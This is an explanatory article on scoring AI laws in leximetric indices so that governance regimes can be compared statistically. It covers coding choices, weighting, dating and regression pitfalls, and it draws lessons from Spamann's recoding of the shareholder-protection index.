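# Coding AI laws into indices to test which governance regimes work

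## Scoring laws, and the AI regimes to be compared

Jurisdictions govern artificial intelligence (AI) in quite different ways. The European Union has one binding law that covers most uses of AI, while China has a series of binding rules for particular services. Singapore publishes detailed voluntary frameworks. The United States has no general federal law, though many of its states have passed AI laws of their own. A jurisdiction's AI regime is everything it has in place to govern AI at a given date, including statutes, regulations, official guidance and the institutions behind them. Legislators, companies and the public want to know which regimes reduce harm, and with what drawbacks. One way to investigate this is to compare regimes statistically, which requires turning the laws into numbers.

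Leximetrics is the practice of scoring legal rules numerically so that researchers can compare them and use them in statistics. A leximetric index consists of indicators, which are single scored questions, such as whether a company must report a serious incident. A coder answers each one by reading the law with a codebook, the written rules for scoring. In the best-known example, from finance, four economists in the 1990s scored the legal protection of shareholders and creditors in 49 countries. They linked the scores to the size of stock markets and to legal origin, the legal family from which a country's law descends. Researchers have since scored labour law, bankruptcy law and constitutions. AI law is much newer, and it is not obvious that the method will work for it.

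### What an index of law measures

In *Leximetrics*, the legal scholars Cooter and Ginsburg (2002) proposed the word, which has since changed meaning, as a name for comparative law based on systematic quantitative work instead of intuition. They counted the words in laws rather than scoring the rules. They mostly studied EU directives, which every member state has to write into its own law, so that roughly the same obligation exists in many national versions. The directive on works councils in multinational companies took 20,676 words of legislation in the United Kingdom and 1,204 in Finland, even after adjusting for some languages needing fewer words than others. Countries with long statutes in one field tended to have long statutes in others too, with a correlation of 0.62 between the length of works-council laws and that of product-liability laws. Cooter and Ginsburg treated length as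 a rough measure of how specific a law is, but it does not show how strict the law is.

*The CBR-LRI dataset*, a paper about an index of labour laws around the world from 1970 to 2013, uses "leximetric coding" in its modern sense. The term means measuring how the content of legal rules varies between countries and over time, for use in statistical work on the social and economic effects of law. According to the paper, anyone who builds an index should explain why they chose its indicators, how they coded and weighted them, and which primary legal sources support each value. Without this information, nobody else can check whether a country's score is right.

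An index of this kind is easy to confuse with other country-level figures, the simplest of which is a count of laws. A count can mislead about how heavily a country regulates AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the United States passed 25 AI-related bills into law between 2016 and 2025, South Korea 17 and China one. Yet when the research firm Cullen International compared 14 jurisdictions in July 2026, it picked out China as the most extensive example of binding AI obligations made through amendments and secondary legislation. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that China makes most of its AI rules as administrative measures, which a count of bills misses. A count also gives a sweeping act the same weight as a minor one, and Stanford HAI warns against treating the volume of laws as a measure of their significance.

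Readiness rankings measure capacity rather than regulation. The 2025 Government AI Readiness Index rates 195 governments on their ability to use AI for public benefit, given their administrative capacity, technology sector and data infrastructure. A country could rank near the top while placing almost no duties on AI companies. For this reason, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports a country's economic and technical capacity as context and gives it no weight in the policy score.

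Finally, opinion surveys record how strict or effective executives, lawyers or citizens believe the rules to be. The answers reflect the law, its enforcement and the general mood about government. They can be useful because a legal text does not show how it is enforced, but they measure beliefs. Some expert surveys, however, are closer to coding laws than to polling opinion. For its Doing Business project, the World Bank relied on a large network of lawyers and other experts around the world (Spamann 2014, *Empirical Comparative Law*). It mostly asked them for the cost, duration and number of procedures in a standard case, and sometimes whether a given provision existed.

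### From a legal text to an outcome

To test what AI laws do, researchers must score the legal text, compare scores between jurisdictions, and relate that comparison to some outcome in the world. Mistakes can enter at every step. For example, a coder scoring South Korea on a duty to protect people from automated decisions would miss rights in its data-protection law if they read only the AI Basic Act, the country's general AI statute. The score would then be wrong before any comparison began.

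Comparing AI laws can mislead because the same legal phrase can cover different things. Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide*, surveyed AI laws in eight jurisdictions and found that the laws meant to apply across many uses generally reserve their strictest duties for the riskiest systems, but differ on which systems those are. Two countries could therefore both earn full marks for "strict duties on high-risk AI" while regulating different products.

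The score describes the law as written, not whether anyone enforces or obeys it. Prabhakar and colleagues state that their framework evaluates what policy provides on paper and does not estimate enforcement or outcomes. A researcher can therefore use an index to measure the law, but has to find the outcome data for a test elsewhere.

The usual way to join the two sides is a regression, an equation whose unknown numbers the researcher estimates from data. In its simplest form it reads:

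**outcome = a + b × law score + controls + error**

The outcome is whatever the law might affect, such as the number of AI incidents per million inhabitants in a year. The constant *a* is the outcome the equation predicts when the law score and all the controls are zero, and is rarely of interest in itself. The coefficient *b* is the main quantity of interest. It is the difference in the outcome associated with one extra point of law score, among jurisdictions that are alike on the controls. If the score ran from 0 to 10 and *b* were −3, the equation would predict 15 fewer incidents per million in a country that scored 8 than in an otherwise similar country that scored 3.

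Controls are other features that may influence the outcome, such as income or the size of the AI industry, and each has its own coefficient. In Spamann's worked example, the outcome is the size of the stock market, the score measures investor protection, and the controls are country size and religion. The error covers everything else that affects the outcome, including chance and unmeasured causes.

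The estimate of *b* can be read as the effect of the law only if the other causes left in the error are unrelated to the law score, and with AI there are good reasons to doubt that. A country with a large AI industry has more to regulate and also more opportunities for things to go wrong. A scandal can also prompt a law, in which case the incidents affect the score. Controls deal with such problems only if the researcher has data on the other cause and the effects of the causes add together as they do in the equation.

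The number of countries is also small, about 200 at most, and far fewer have AI regimes worth scoring. With eight jurisdictions, an equation with *a*, *b* and three controls has five numbers to estimate and only three observations to spare. Spamann concludes that comparative evidence alone will hardly ever establish a causal claim. He still thinks it valuable, because it can narrow the set of plausible theories, and one well-chosen country can refute a claim that something always happens. These seem the right aims for comparing AI laws too.

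A law's apparent effect can depend on whether the data cover one year or several. A cross-section compares many jurisdictions at a single point in time, while panel data follow the same countries, states or firms over several years. Suppose, using invented figures, that country A has a strict AI law and 50 incidents this year, while country B has no such law and 30 incidents. In the cross-section, the law looks ineffective or even harmful. But suppose that in the year before A's law took effect, A had 40 incidents and B had 10. A's total then rose by 10 and B's by 20, so the country with the law had the smaller increase. This kind of reversal can happen whenever countries start from very different levels.

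Countries with different AI laws also differ in other ways that can affect investment. Prabhakar and colleagues cite private AI investment in 2024 of $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. A cross-sectional comparison could not credibly attribute that whole gap to American law.

With a panel, the researcher can give every country its own constant *a*, known as a country fixed effect. This removes from the comparison anything that stays the same within a country over the period, such as its legal tradition, even if nobody has measured it. It does not remove anything that changes at about the same time as the law. Extra years also add less information than they seem to. Eight countries over five years make 40 rows of data, but Japan's figure for this year is not independent of its figure for last year. The more immediate problem for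 AI is that the panels are short. Japan's AI law came fully into force in September 2025 and South Korea's in January 2026, so there is little data from after the laws took effect to compare with earlier data.

### The regimes as they stand in late 2026

The table outlines eight regimes. It draws mainly on Prabhakar and colleagues, who cover national policy up to 15 August 2026. The EU row also uses European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026. The row for the American states also uses Cullen International's July comparison.

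| Regime | Binding or voluntary | One general law or many rules |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Binding; full effect in August 2028 | One general law, the AI Act |
| South Korea | Binding | One general law, the AI Basic Act |
| Japan | A statute without fines or criminal penalties for companies; otherwise voluntary guidance | One general law, plus guidance by sector |
| Singapore | Voluntary | Several frameworks, beside ordinary sector law |
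| China | Binding | Many separate rules; no general AI law |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary principles, which existing regulators apply within their powers | No general AI law |
| United States, federal | Mostly voluntary standards and executive policy; older laws still bind | No general AI law; many separate instruments |
| United States, states | Binding where a state has legislated | Many separate laws, different in each state |

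Several of these entries would be hard to code. Japan's AI Promotion Act is a statute that lets the government request information, issue guidance and disclose noncompliance. An indicator based only on whether a country has an AI law would group Japan with the EU, while one based on fines would group it with Singapore. Both classifications are correct, so an index needs to score legal status and penalties separately.

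The EU entry depends on the date. The AI Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, its rules for general-purpose models (those behind systems such as ChatGPT) since August 2025, and most of the rest since August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. A coder who scored the Act as published in July 2024 would credit the EU with obligations that no company yet had to meet.

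A law coded as "binding" can still be lightly enforced or unclear, as South Korea's AI Basic Act illustrates. In October 2026, 심 (2026) reported in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* that the country had put guidance ahead of punishment in the Act's first year. A month later, the technology reporter 김 (2026) relayed criticism in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that the Act leaves it unclear who owes which duties. In early November, a national committee decided to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, with separate legislation for defence and security, which the Act excludes, according to 김 (2026) in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. Because the text may soon change, South Korea's score needs a date, as the EU's does.

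The United Kingdom and the US federal government present the opposite problem. Neither has a general AI statute, but companies there are still subject to other laws. Hilliard and colleagues found that enforcement against AI companies typically concerns data protection, intellectual property, discrimination and deceptive practices. Much of the law on those subjects is older than the current wave of AI. An index that scored only AI-specific rules would therefore understate how much law applies to AI companies in both countries.

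The American states deserve their own row because they may be the best material for a statistical test. They share a currency, a federal government and a national market, but their AI laws differ widely. Stanford HAI counts 150 AI-related bills that state legislatures passed in 2025. California had enacted 62 since 2016, while Missouri and Rhode Island had enacted none. Bill counts have the weakness already described, but these at least show there is variation to study.

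### What it would mean for a regime to work

The outcome used in a regression determines what it means for a governance regime to "work". Three outcomes have enough data to be worth examining: AI incidents, investment, and the practices of companies and users.

Incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, are the most direct measure of whether a regime works. Most binding AI rules exist to prevent harm, so a regime that leaves the harm unchanged has failed at its main purpose, however well drafted it is. Incident counts are not sufficient on their own, because a country could lower them by scaring companies away from offering AI products at all, which few people would call a success.

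Investment measures part of that cost. If strict rules drive money and new companies elsewhere, people living under those rules may lose useful products and jobs, and the harm may move with the companies. If investment holds up, a common objection to regulation is much weaker. Investment doesn't measure safety, so a regime that attracts a lot of capital could still be dangerous.

A law is unlikely to reduce incidents unless it changes practices, such as whether companies test systems before release, label synthetic images or document their models, and whether users notice the labels and act differently. If incidents fell after a new law but company practices had not changed, the law would be an unlikely explanation. Practices also tend to change sooner than accident figures, which helps because the oldest general AI laws have been in force for only a couple of years.

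The regression estimates a separate *b* for each outcome but does not determine how to weigh one outcome against another. If a regime cut incidents by a tenth and investment by a twentieth, whether it had worked would depend on how serious the incidents were and what the investment would have paid for.

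## How a legal text becomes a score

To produce the law score used in a regression, index builders must decide which laws to read and as of what date, what to ask about them, how many points each answer earns, and how to combine the points. Two competent teams can score the same statute differently because they made different choices.

The Centre for Business Research (CBR) at the University of Cambridge has been coding laws since 2005. Its Labour Regulation Index now covers 117 countries from 1970 to 2022 (Deakin, Armour and colleagues, CBR, 2025). Two smaller indices cover shareholder and creditor protection in 30 countries from 1990 to 2013. The labour index has 40 indicators, so even the edition that ended in 2013 held around 200,000 scores. Each dataset comes as a spreadsheet of scores with a codebook that lists the legal sources. The CBR invites corrections on its *Leximetric datasets*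 page because errors are possible at this scale.

A long record of coded laws can help forecast the effect of a new one. In a study for the UK government, the Cambridge team scored the Employment Rights Act 2025 with the index's own coding rules, then estimated its effect from what had followed similar changes in UK law. The Centre for Business Research's *Digitalisation and the Future of Work* reports that they predicted a rise of about a tenth of a percentage point in the employment rate. Nobody can make that kind of forecast for an AI bill yet, because there are too few past AI laws to learn from, but the coding procedure is easier to apply to AI.

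### Deciding what counts as AI law

Before writing an index's questions, researchers must decide which texts to include, and recent studies of AI regulation differ on this choice. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, includes only binding instruments, because people who mistake voluntary guidelines for law will believe they have protections that do not exist. This rule excludes the United Kingdom, whose "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" imposes no legal requirements. It leaves five instruments: the EU's AI Act, China's 2023 measures on generative AI, President Biden's executive order on AI, and bills in Canada and Brazil. The paper compares them on eleven metrics, including who enforces the law, what sanctions are available, and whether the rules apply before a product reaches the market or only after harm occurs.

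Prabhakar and colleagues score a much wider set of documents, which they call a national policy portfolio. It can include laws, regulations, executive orders, strategies, official guidance, institutional mandates and budgets. They record legal force as a separate item, so Singapore's detailed voluntary guidance gets credit for its content and a low mark for its force. A binding-only rule would leave it out. The wider set seems better for studying outcomes, because voluntary guidance may well change what companies do, and researchers can only find out if someone has coded it. Researchers who want only binding law can drop the rest later.

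Laws that never mention AI are harder to classify. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has said the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to AI systems that companies use to deny people credit, jobs or housing. The Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission have issued guidance on how hiring software could violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. In the EU, data-protection and medical-device law apply alongside the AI Act, and a 2024 directive covers liability for defective products. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* describes all of these, and one of its metrics records whether a law is new or an older law that regulators have adapted to AI.

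Comparative lawyers call rules that do the same job under different names functional equivalents. For example, some countries make new employees serve a "probation period" before the law protects them from unfair dismissal, and others call this a "qualifying period". Both delay protection, so *The CBR-LRI dataset* treats them as one rule with one score in the Cambridge labour index.

Leaving out functional equivalents can badly distort a statistical result. In an invented country, data-protection and product-liability law already deserves 3 points out of 5 for protecting people from AI harms. The country passes an AI act that raises the true score to 4, and incidents then fall by 6 per million inhabitants. A coder who reads only laws with "AI" in the title records a rise from 1 to 4. Spreading the same fall in incidents over three points instead of one shrinks the estimated effect per point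 from 6 to 2.

An index has to limit which laws it counts, since contract law and criminal law also apply to AI companies. A workable rule is to count a law if it does what the indicator measures. If an indicator measures whether people injured by a faulty AI product can claim compensation, then product-liability law counts, whatever its title and age. Prabhakar and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI agents, systems that carry out several steps through other software before a person checks the result. A country with no rules that mention agents can still earn credit if its general duties on risk, human oversight or cybersecurity cover what agents do.

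### Fixing the date and the list

A coder following Prabhakar and colleagues writes an inventory before giving any score. The coder records the cutoff date, the level of government, the types of document and the procedure for translations, and lists every instrument with its official title, date and legal status. Writing the inventory first stops the coder from adding a document to raise the score after seeing a weak result. When the law changes, the coder creates a new version and keeps the old score.

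The five instruments in *Comparing Apples to Oranges* show how quickly an undated comparison becomes out of date. By the time the paper appeared, only the EU and Chinese instruments were law. President Trump had revoked the American order, Canada's bill had stalled, and Brazil's was still before its Chamber of Deputies.

Even with a cutoff date, coders need a rule for laws that have passed but do not yet apply. The Cambridge team scores a statute from the year it comes into force and a court decision from the year it is published. Prabhakar and colleagues also count instruments that a government has adopted by the cutoff. The EU's postponed duties for high-risk AI therefore add nothing to its score today under the Cambridge rule, but can already add to it under the Prabhakar rule.

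The best date to assign to a law probably depends on the outcome being studied. The date of entry into force suits a study of incidents, because nobody has to comply with a duty before it applies. Investors look ahead, though, and may react when a law passes or even earlier. Recording both the date of passage and the date of entry into force takes little work.

An index also needs a rule for countries where the law varies by region. For labour law, the Cambridge team codes the law of the region where the most significant companies are based or, failing that, federal law, or sometimes a mixture. For AI in the United States, that would probably mean scoring the whole country on California's law. Prabhakar and colleagues exclude state law unless the study declares otherwise, which would leave out California's law. Either rule poorly describes what an AI company in Texas must do. A study of the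 American states would avoid the problem by scoring each state separately.

### Choosing indicators and writing the codebook

A worry such as "misuse of powerful models" is too broad to score, so Prabhakar and colleagues break it into questions that can be answered from a legal text: what testing the policy requires, who is responsible for the testing, whether the policy controls access to the model, and whether it requires incident reporting. They split a question when its parts can vary independently, and merge two questions when the same provision would score points on both.

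Some coding questions assume the answer to the research question. Earlier indices described labour law in terms of its "costs", "strictness" or "rigidity". The Cambridge team avoids those words because it wants to test whether labour law harms the economy, and a score that already counts protection as a cost cannot test that fairly. An AI index that graded laws by their "burden on developers" would have the same flaw if it were used to study how those laws affect investment.

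It also helps if coders can answer a question without much discretion, which *Comparing Apples to Oranges* makes a condition for its metrics. But one of its eleven metrics, the "maturity" of a jurisdiction's digital legal landscape, seems hard to grade that way. Others, such as how far companies and civil society took part in drafting, depend on information that the law does not contain.

The codebook then attaches numbers to the possible answers. *The CBR-LRI dataset* distinguishes three ways to do this:

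- **Yes or no.** A country scores 1 if reinstatement is the normal remedy for unfair dismissal and 0 if there is no right to it.
- **Conversion.** Where the law itself contains a number, such as the maximum length of a fixed-term contract, the coder converts it to a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Graduated scores.** The coder chooses a value between 0 and 1 according to how strongly the law protects workers.

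The Cambridge team mostly uses graduated scores because they capture more of the difference between countries. Such scores also allow partial credit for a default rule, which applies unless the parties agree otherwise. The score stays close to 1 if opting out is difficult and falls to about 0.5 or below if it is easy.

Graduated scores require careful wording. Suppose a codebook gives an AI law 0 for no duty to report serious incidents, 0.5 for a duty on some companies, and 1 for a duty on all companies backed by fines. A law that binds every company but has no fines fits none of these scores. Neither does a law that binds only a handful of the largest developers but backs the duty with heavy fines. The scale combines coverage and penalties, and scoring them as two separate indicators would solve the problem.

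### Scoring each provision

The Cambridge coders work from statutes, decrees and court judgments, in the original language or an official English translation wherever possible. They use textbooks to check how lawyers interpret a provision. If the meaning is still unclear, they ask an expert in that country what the law is, but not what score it deserves. The central team gives every score itself. It cites Spamann's argument that local lawyers scoring their own country will each interpret whatever a question leaves unspecified in their own way, so differences between the lawyers would produce differences in the scores.

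After a keyword search, the coder in Prabhakar and colleagues' procedure has to read the surrounding text to see whom a provision binds, check whether a later law has amended it, cite the operative words and explain why they justify the score. Independent evaluators do this separately before discussing their differences, and their original scores stay on record so that others can measure how closely they agreed.

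At conferences, lawyers sometimes told the Cambridge team that a country's score looked wrong given how its law worked in practice. The team corrects a score if it has misread the law, but it won't change one based on such impressions. If some scores reflected enforcement and others did not, nobody could tell whether a low number meant a weak law or a weak regulator. The team suggests combining the legal score with a separate measure, such as the World Bank's Rule of Law index. An AI researcher could do the same with data on investigations and fines, if regulators published them.

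Coders also encounter documents they cannot find or read reliably. Prabhakar and colleagues let coders record a provision as "absent" only if a defined search supports that finding. If the search is inconclusive, the provision is "not scorable" and drops out of the average, and the remaining provisions receive more weight. Suppose three equally weighted provisions score 4, 2 and "not scorable". The average is 3. If the coder had marked the third provision "absent", which earns 1 point, the average would have fallen to 2.33 because the country had published its rules poorly.

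Dropping the item also has a drawback, because it amounts to assuming that the unseen provision is about as good as the ones the coder could see. This may overrate a government that publishes its best rules and keeps the rest obscure. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore require every result to include the share of items scored, and they give no overall score when an entire category cannot be scored.

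### The Platform Work Index

The existing index most similar to an AI-law index is probably the Platform Work Index, which the Centre for Business Research published in 2025. Platform workers find jobs through apps, for instance in delivery or ride-hailing, and companies often treat them as self-employed. The index measures how far labour and social-security law covered them anyway in 95 countries from 2016 to 2025. One lawyer on the team scored each country, a colleague reviewed the scores, and the team then checked all the scores together for consistency.

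On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.06 to 0.27 over the decade. Among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it rose from 0.13 to 0.46. But the Centre for Business Research reports that 52 countries scored zero at both the start and the end. Statisticians can use these countries as a comparison for those that acted. The scores also show that coders can build a time series for a new area of law while legislatures and courts are still developing it.

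The index overlaps with AI in algorithmic management, the use of software to assign work, monitor people and rate them. It covers this only indirectly, because it measures employment status. Its published description mentions no separate indicator for algorithmic management, such as a right to have a person review an automated suspension. But courts have treated remote surveillance and performance rankings as evidence that platforms control workers enough for them to count as employees. Such a ruling can raise a country's score without restricting the surveillance.

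According to the European Labour Authority (2025), the EU's 2024 directive on platform work presumes that platform workers are employees unless the platform proves otherwise, and promotes transparency, oversight and accountability in algorithmic management. A country that adopted only the rules on algorithms would probably score little higher on an index of employment status. Anyone adapting the Cambridge work to AI would have to write new indicators for algorithmic management.

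### A framework for scoring national AI policy

The August 2026 framework of Prabhakar and colleagues comes with a full set of such questions. It has five categories and 25 criteria.

| Category | Criteria |
|---|---|
| AI risk governance and safety | Safety standards; limits on what systems can access; red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and auditing; human oversight and intervention; long-term governance and resilient infrastructure |
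| Effectiveness and feasibility | Institutional capacity and authority; clarity; enforceability; measurability; resources; incentives |
| Comprehensiveness and scope | Coverage of the AI lifecycle; range of risks; stakeholder inclusion; adaptability to new technology; international harmonisation |
| User rights, protection and agency | Fairness and non-discrimination; transparency and explainability; privacy and data protection; accountability and oversight |
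| Socioeconomic impact and innovation | Societal benefit; innovation; economic growth; social equity; public trust |

Each criterion divides into sub-criteria, and these receive the scores. The coder picks one of five anchors, which are short descriptions in ascending order:

1. **Absent:** a defined search finds no relevant provision.
2. **Minimal or vague:** the policy acknowledges the issue but makes no specific commitment and names nobody responsible.
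3. **Basic or partial:** there is a concrete provision, but its scope or authority is incomplete.
4. **Substantial or clear:** clear provisions cover the main points and identify how the commitment works.
5. **Comprehensive or specified:** the provisions are detailed and name the responsible actor and the procedure, with enforcement where the question calls for it.

The coder may choose a description only if the whole description fits the policy, so an otherwise thin policy cannot score a 5 because of one excellent clause.

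Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet applied the framework to a complete national portfolio, but they give an example for legal force, one sub-criterion of enforceability. The example considers only each jurisdiction's named AI instrument. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act both score 5 because they are binding primary legislation. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework scores 2 because it is detailed but non-binding official guidance. Singapore might well score higher if a wider portfolio were considered, because it also has binding law for particular sectors.

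The framework scores documents rather than results, so even its "effectiveness and feasibility" category measures only whether a policy looks ready to work. Prabhakar and colleagues leave comparisons with incident data, enforcement records and economic outcomes to later studies, which they say would need observations over time and a design that can identify causes.

The overall score can mislead such a study because it rewards support for research and startups as well as safety duties. If countries with high totals attracted more investment, the reason might be their public funding rather than their regulation. Using the category scores separately would avoid that confusion.

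### Weighting and adding up

The overall score in the framework is a weighted sum:

**S = sum of (category weight × criterion weight × sub-criterion weight × score)**

The sum runs over every sub-criterion. At each level the weights add up to 1, so *S* stays between 1 and 5. By default, each category has a weight of 20%, split equally among its criteria, and each criterion's weight is split equally among its sub-criteria. Researchers may choose other weights, but they must declare and justify them before scoring and also report the result under the default weights.

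Even with equal weights, each question's share of the total score depends on how the framework groups its questions. Privacy counts for 5% of the total because the rights category has four criteria, while enforceability counts for 3.3% because effectiveness has six. Legal force is one of at least four sub-criteria of enforceability, so it contributes at most 0.83% of the total. If a country turned its voluntary guidance into a statute and so moved from 2 to 5 on legal force, that change alone would raise its overall score by at most 0.025 points, which many lawyers would find strangely low.

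A smaller invented example shows how much a ranking can depend on the weights. Regime A has a binding law with little detail, and regime B has detailed voluntary guidance.

| | Legal force | Testing duty | Incident reporting | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime A | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Regime B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.33 | 2.8 |

With equal weights, B scores higher. If legal force counts for 60% and the other two indicators for 20% each, A scores higher by a full point. A scores higher than B once legal force counts for more than 40%, assuming the other two indicators split the rest equally. Nothing in either country's law determines whether the right weight for legal force is above or below 40%.

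Weights do not always matter this much. The Cambridge team calculated its overall labour score both as the average of all 40 indicators and as the average of its five areas of law. The two versions had a correlation of 0.998 across all countries and years. However, the five areas contain similar numbers of indicators, so the test changed the weights only slightly. The team recommends equal weights unless there is a compelling reason to use others. It mentions giving worker representation extra weight in Germany, where it is central to the system, but warns that such adjustments are mostly guesswork without supporting data.

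The spacing of the anchors causes a similar problem. Anchor 5 describes a stronger provision than anchor 4, and 4 a stronger one than 3, but nobody has shown that the two steps are the same size. Prabhakar and colleagues say that their numbers do not establish equal intervals, yet averaging the scores treats the steps as equal. Suppose the step from "clear" to "comprehensive" is worth three of the lower steps, so that the top anchor deserves 7 points. The anchors keep their order, but with equal weights A now averages 3.67 and B still averages 3.33, so their ranking reverses.

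The regression makes the same assumption, because *b* is the same for every extra point of law. If most of the benefit comes from moving from a vague promise to a concrete duty, *b* will blend that large effect with the small effects of later refinements. A researcher can instead estimate a separate effect for each anchor, but that requires estimating four numbers instead of one, and eight jurisdictions provide little data for that.

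If one regime scores at least as high as another on every indicator, and higher on at least one, it ranks ahead whatever positive weights and spacing a researcher chooses. A and B do not meet that condition, and neither will many real pairs, such as a strict statute with little detail and a thorough voluntary code. In those cases, publishing every individual score, as the Cambridge team does, lets readers who disagree with the weights recalculate the total.

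## The disputed scoring of investor-protection law

Publishing individual scores lets other people find mistakes. A legal scholar rechecked the 1990s index of shareholder protection and found most countries' totals wrong, but by then well over 100 published studies had used it. Critics also attacked the choice of questions, the claim that better law produces bigger stock markets, and the treatment of enforcement. An index of AI law will face the same objections, so its designers would benefit from knowing which ones changed the results.

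### Six points for shareholders

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (1998), in *Law and Finance*, started from the idea that a share's value depends on the rights that come with it. A minority shareholder owns too little of a company to control it, and needs the law's protection if managers or a dominant owner divert its money to themselves. The four economists scored this legal protection in 49 countries that each had at least five domestic listed companies in 1993 that were neither financial firms nor partly state-owned. For the United States, they mostly used Delaware law, where many large companies are incorporated.

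The antidirector rights index gives a country one point for each of six rules, so its total runs from 0 to 6. The last two columns of the table give the share of common-law and French-law countries that earned each point in the original scoring.

| Item | A country earns the point if | Common law | French law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting by mail | shareholders can mail their vote to the company | 39% | 5% |
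| Shares not blocked | companies cannot make shareholders deposit their shares before a meeting, which stops them selling for several days | 100% | 57% |
| Minority seats on the board | shareholders can put all their votes on one candidate, or minorities can name a proportional number of directors | 28% | 29% |
| Oppressed minorities | holders of 10% or less can challenge decisions in court, or can make the company buy them out if they object to a fundamental change such as a merger | 94% | 29% |
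| Preemptive rights | existing shareholders get the first chance to buy new shares, unless shareholders vote to waive this | 44% | 62% |
| Calling a meeting | holders of 10% of the share capital, or less, can call an extraordinary meeting | 94% | 52% |

Common-law countries averaged 4.00 points, Scandinavian countries 3.00, and French-law and German-law countries 2.33 each. Wealth did not explain the pattern, since the richest quarter of countries averaged 2.75 and the poorest quarter 2.92. A separate index of creditors' rights, scored from 0 to 4, averaged 3.11 in common-law countries and 1.58 in French-law countries.

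La Porta and colleagues then asked whether the rules affected who owns companies. They reasoned that where the law protects small investors badly, those investors will pay little for shares and big owners will keep large stakes to protect themselves. They measured the combined stake of the three biggest shareholders in each of a country's largest private-sector listed companies. It averaged 54% in French-law countries and 43% in common-law countries. In a regression with controls such as national income and inequality, an extra 1.6 points on the index was associated with a combined stake about 5 percentage points smaller. A 1997 paper by the same economists had also linked higher scores to larger stock markets. These results suggested that a country could develop its stock market by strengthening its shareholder law.

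The German-law countries did not fit this account well. They scored as low as the French-law countries, yet a company's three biggest shareholders held only 34% on average, less than in the common-law countries. La Porta and colleagues attributed this to the East Asian members of the group, where American law had influenced company law. But South Korea scored only 2 and still had one of the lowest concentrations of ownership in the sample.

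### Recoding the law of 46 countries

Lawyers had objected for years to particular countries' scores, but the definitions were so loose that it was hard to prove any score wrong. Holger Spamann tried to settle the matter by recoding the law. The full analysis circulated in 2008 as *'Law and Finance' Revisited*, and a finance journal published it in 2010 as *The 'Antidirector Rights Index' Revisited*.

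Local lawyers answered a questionnaire about their country's law and often many rounds of follow-up questions. Spamann checked their answers against statutes, court decisions and legal commentaries, then scored every country with the same 15-page codebook. A 197-page appendix cites the law behind the scores. Spamann excluded Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe because no suitable lawyer there would reply. The original team had collected its data without lawyers, mostly from secondary sources such as country guides by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse.

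The recoding changed the totals for 33 of the 46 countries. The correlation between the old and new totals was 0.53, so either set accounts for only about 28% of the variation in the other. La Porta and colleagues had named Belgium, with 0 points, and the United States, with 5, as examples of the low and high ends of their scale. After the recoding, both countries had 2 points.

The item on oppressed minorities had the most errors. The original coders gave the point to 24 of the 46 countries. Spamann found that every country except Mexico and Pakistan let small shareholders either challenge major decisions in court or demand a buyout. These rights vary greatly in usefulness, for instance because of what a lawsuit costs. The original coders may have given the point only where the rights looked effective, although the definition requires only that the right exist.

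In the original data, that item accounted for 0.66 of the 1.67 points by which common-law countries led French-law ones, more than any other item. After the correction, 15 of 16 common-law countries and 19 of 20 French-law countries earn the point, so it no longer separates the two groups.

Other errors came from scoring the same rule differently in different countries. In both Finland and the United States, shareholders had cumulative voting (the right to put all their votes on one candidate) only if their company chose to adopt it, but the original coders gave the point to the United States and not to Finland. Austria and Germany had almost identical provisions on preemptive rights, but only Austria earned the point. In both cases, either score would have been defensible if the coders had given it to both countries.

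Sometimes the coders seem to have scored what companies did instead of what the law required. German and American law both let a company decide whether shareholders had to deposit their shares before a meeting. The original index gave Germany 0 and the United States 1, apparently because German companies commonly required the deposit and American companies did not. Whether a practice comes from law or habit may not matter to an investor, but it matters to a researcher testing whether law shapes company practice, because a score that already includes the practice will correlate with it automatically.

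Spamann also tested whether another reading of the definitions would support the original scores. One reading, which keeps the American total at 5, counts rules that the law merely permits companies to adopt. Most other countries then gain points too, the averages for common-law and civil-law countries become 4.38 and 4.37, and the correlation with the original index falls to 0.28. Spamann's main results use corrected scores that count default rules, which apply unless a company opts out. This reading comes closest to the original index, so it is the most favorable to the original findings.

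An earlier check had caught far fewer mistakes. The economists Marco Pagano and Paolo Volpin sent local experts a table of the existing scores and asked for current answers, in order to extend the index to later years. The experts pointed out only eight errors. Spamann attributes this to each expert interpreting the vague definitions in whatever way made the existing score correct. Anyone having an AI index rechecked should therefore hide the old scores from the checkers.

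### Which findings survived

Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2008), including three of the original four economists, replied to an early version of the recoding with a rebuilt index. The table gives each legal family's average score on all three versions of the index.

| Legal family | Original index | Spamann's corrected index | Rebuilt index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common law | 4.00 | 3.94 | 4.22 |
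| French | 2.33 | 3.40 | 2.90 |
| German | 2.33 | 4.17 | 3.50 |
| Scandinavian | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.63 |
| All civil law | 2.42 | 3.63 | 3.11 |

On the corrected index, common-law countries no longer lead. German-law countries have the highest average and French-law countries still have the lowest, but the remaining gap between common-law and French-law countries could easily be due to chance.

The link with stock markets also weakened. On the original index, one extra point went with a stock market larger by 13% of national income, counting only shares held by outside investors. On the corrected index the estimate is 7%, with a margin of error from about −5% to 19%. Spamann reran six regressions of this kind, with different measures of market size and different controls. The original index had a statistically significant effect in four and the corrected index in none. This removes the evidence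 for the link but doesn't disprove it, because the margin of error still includes the original 13%.

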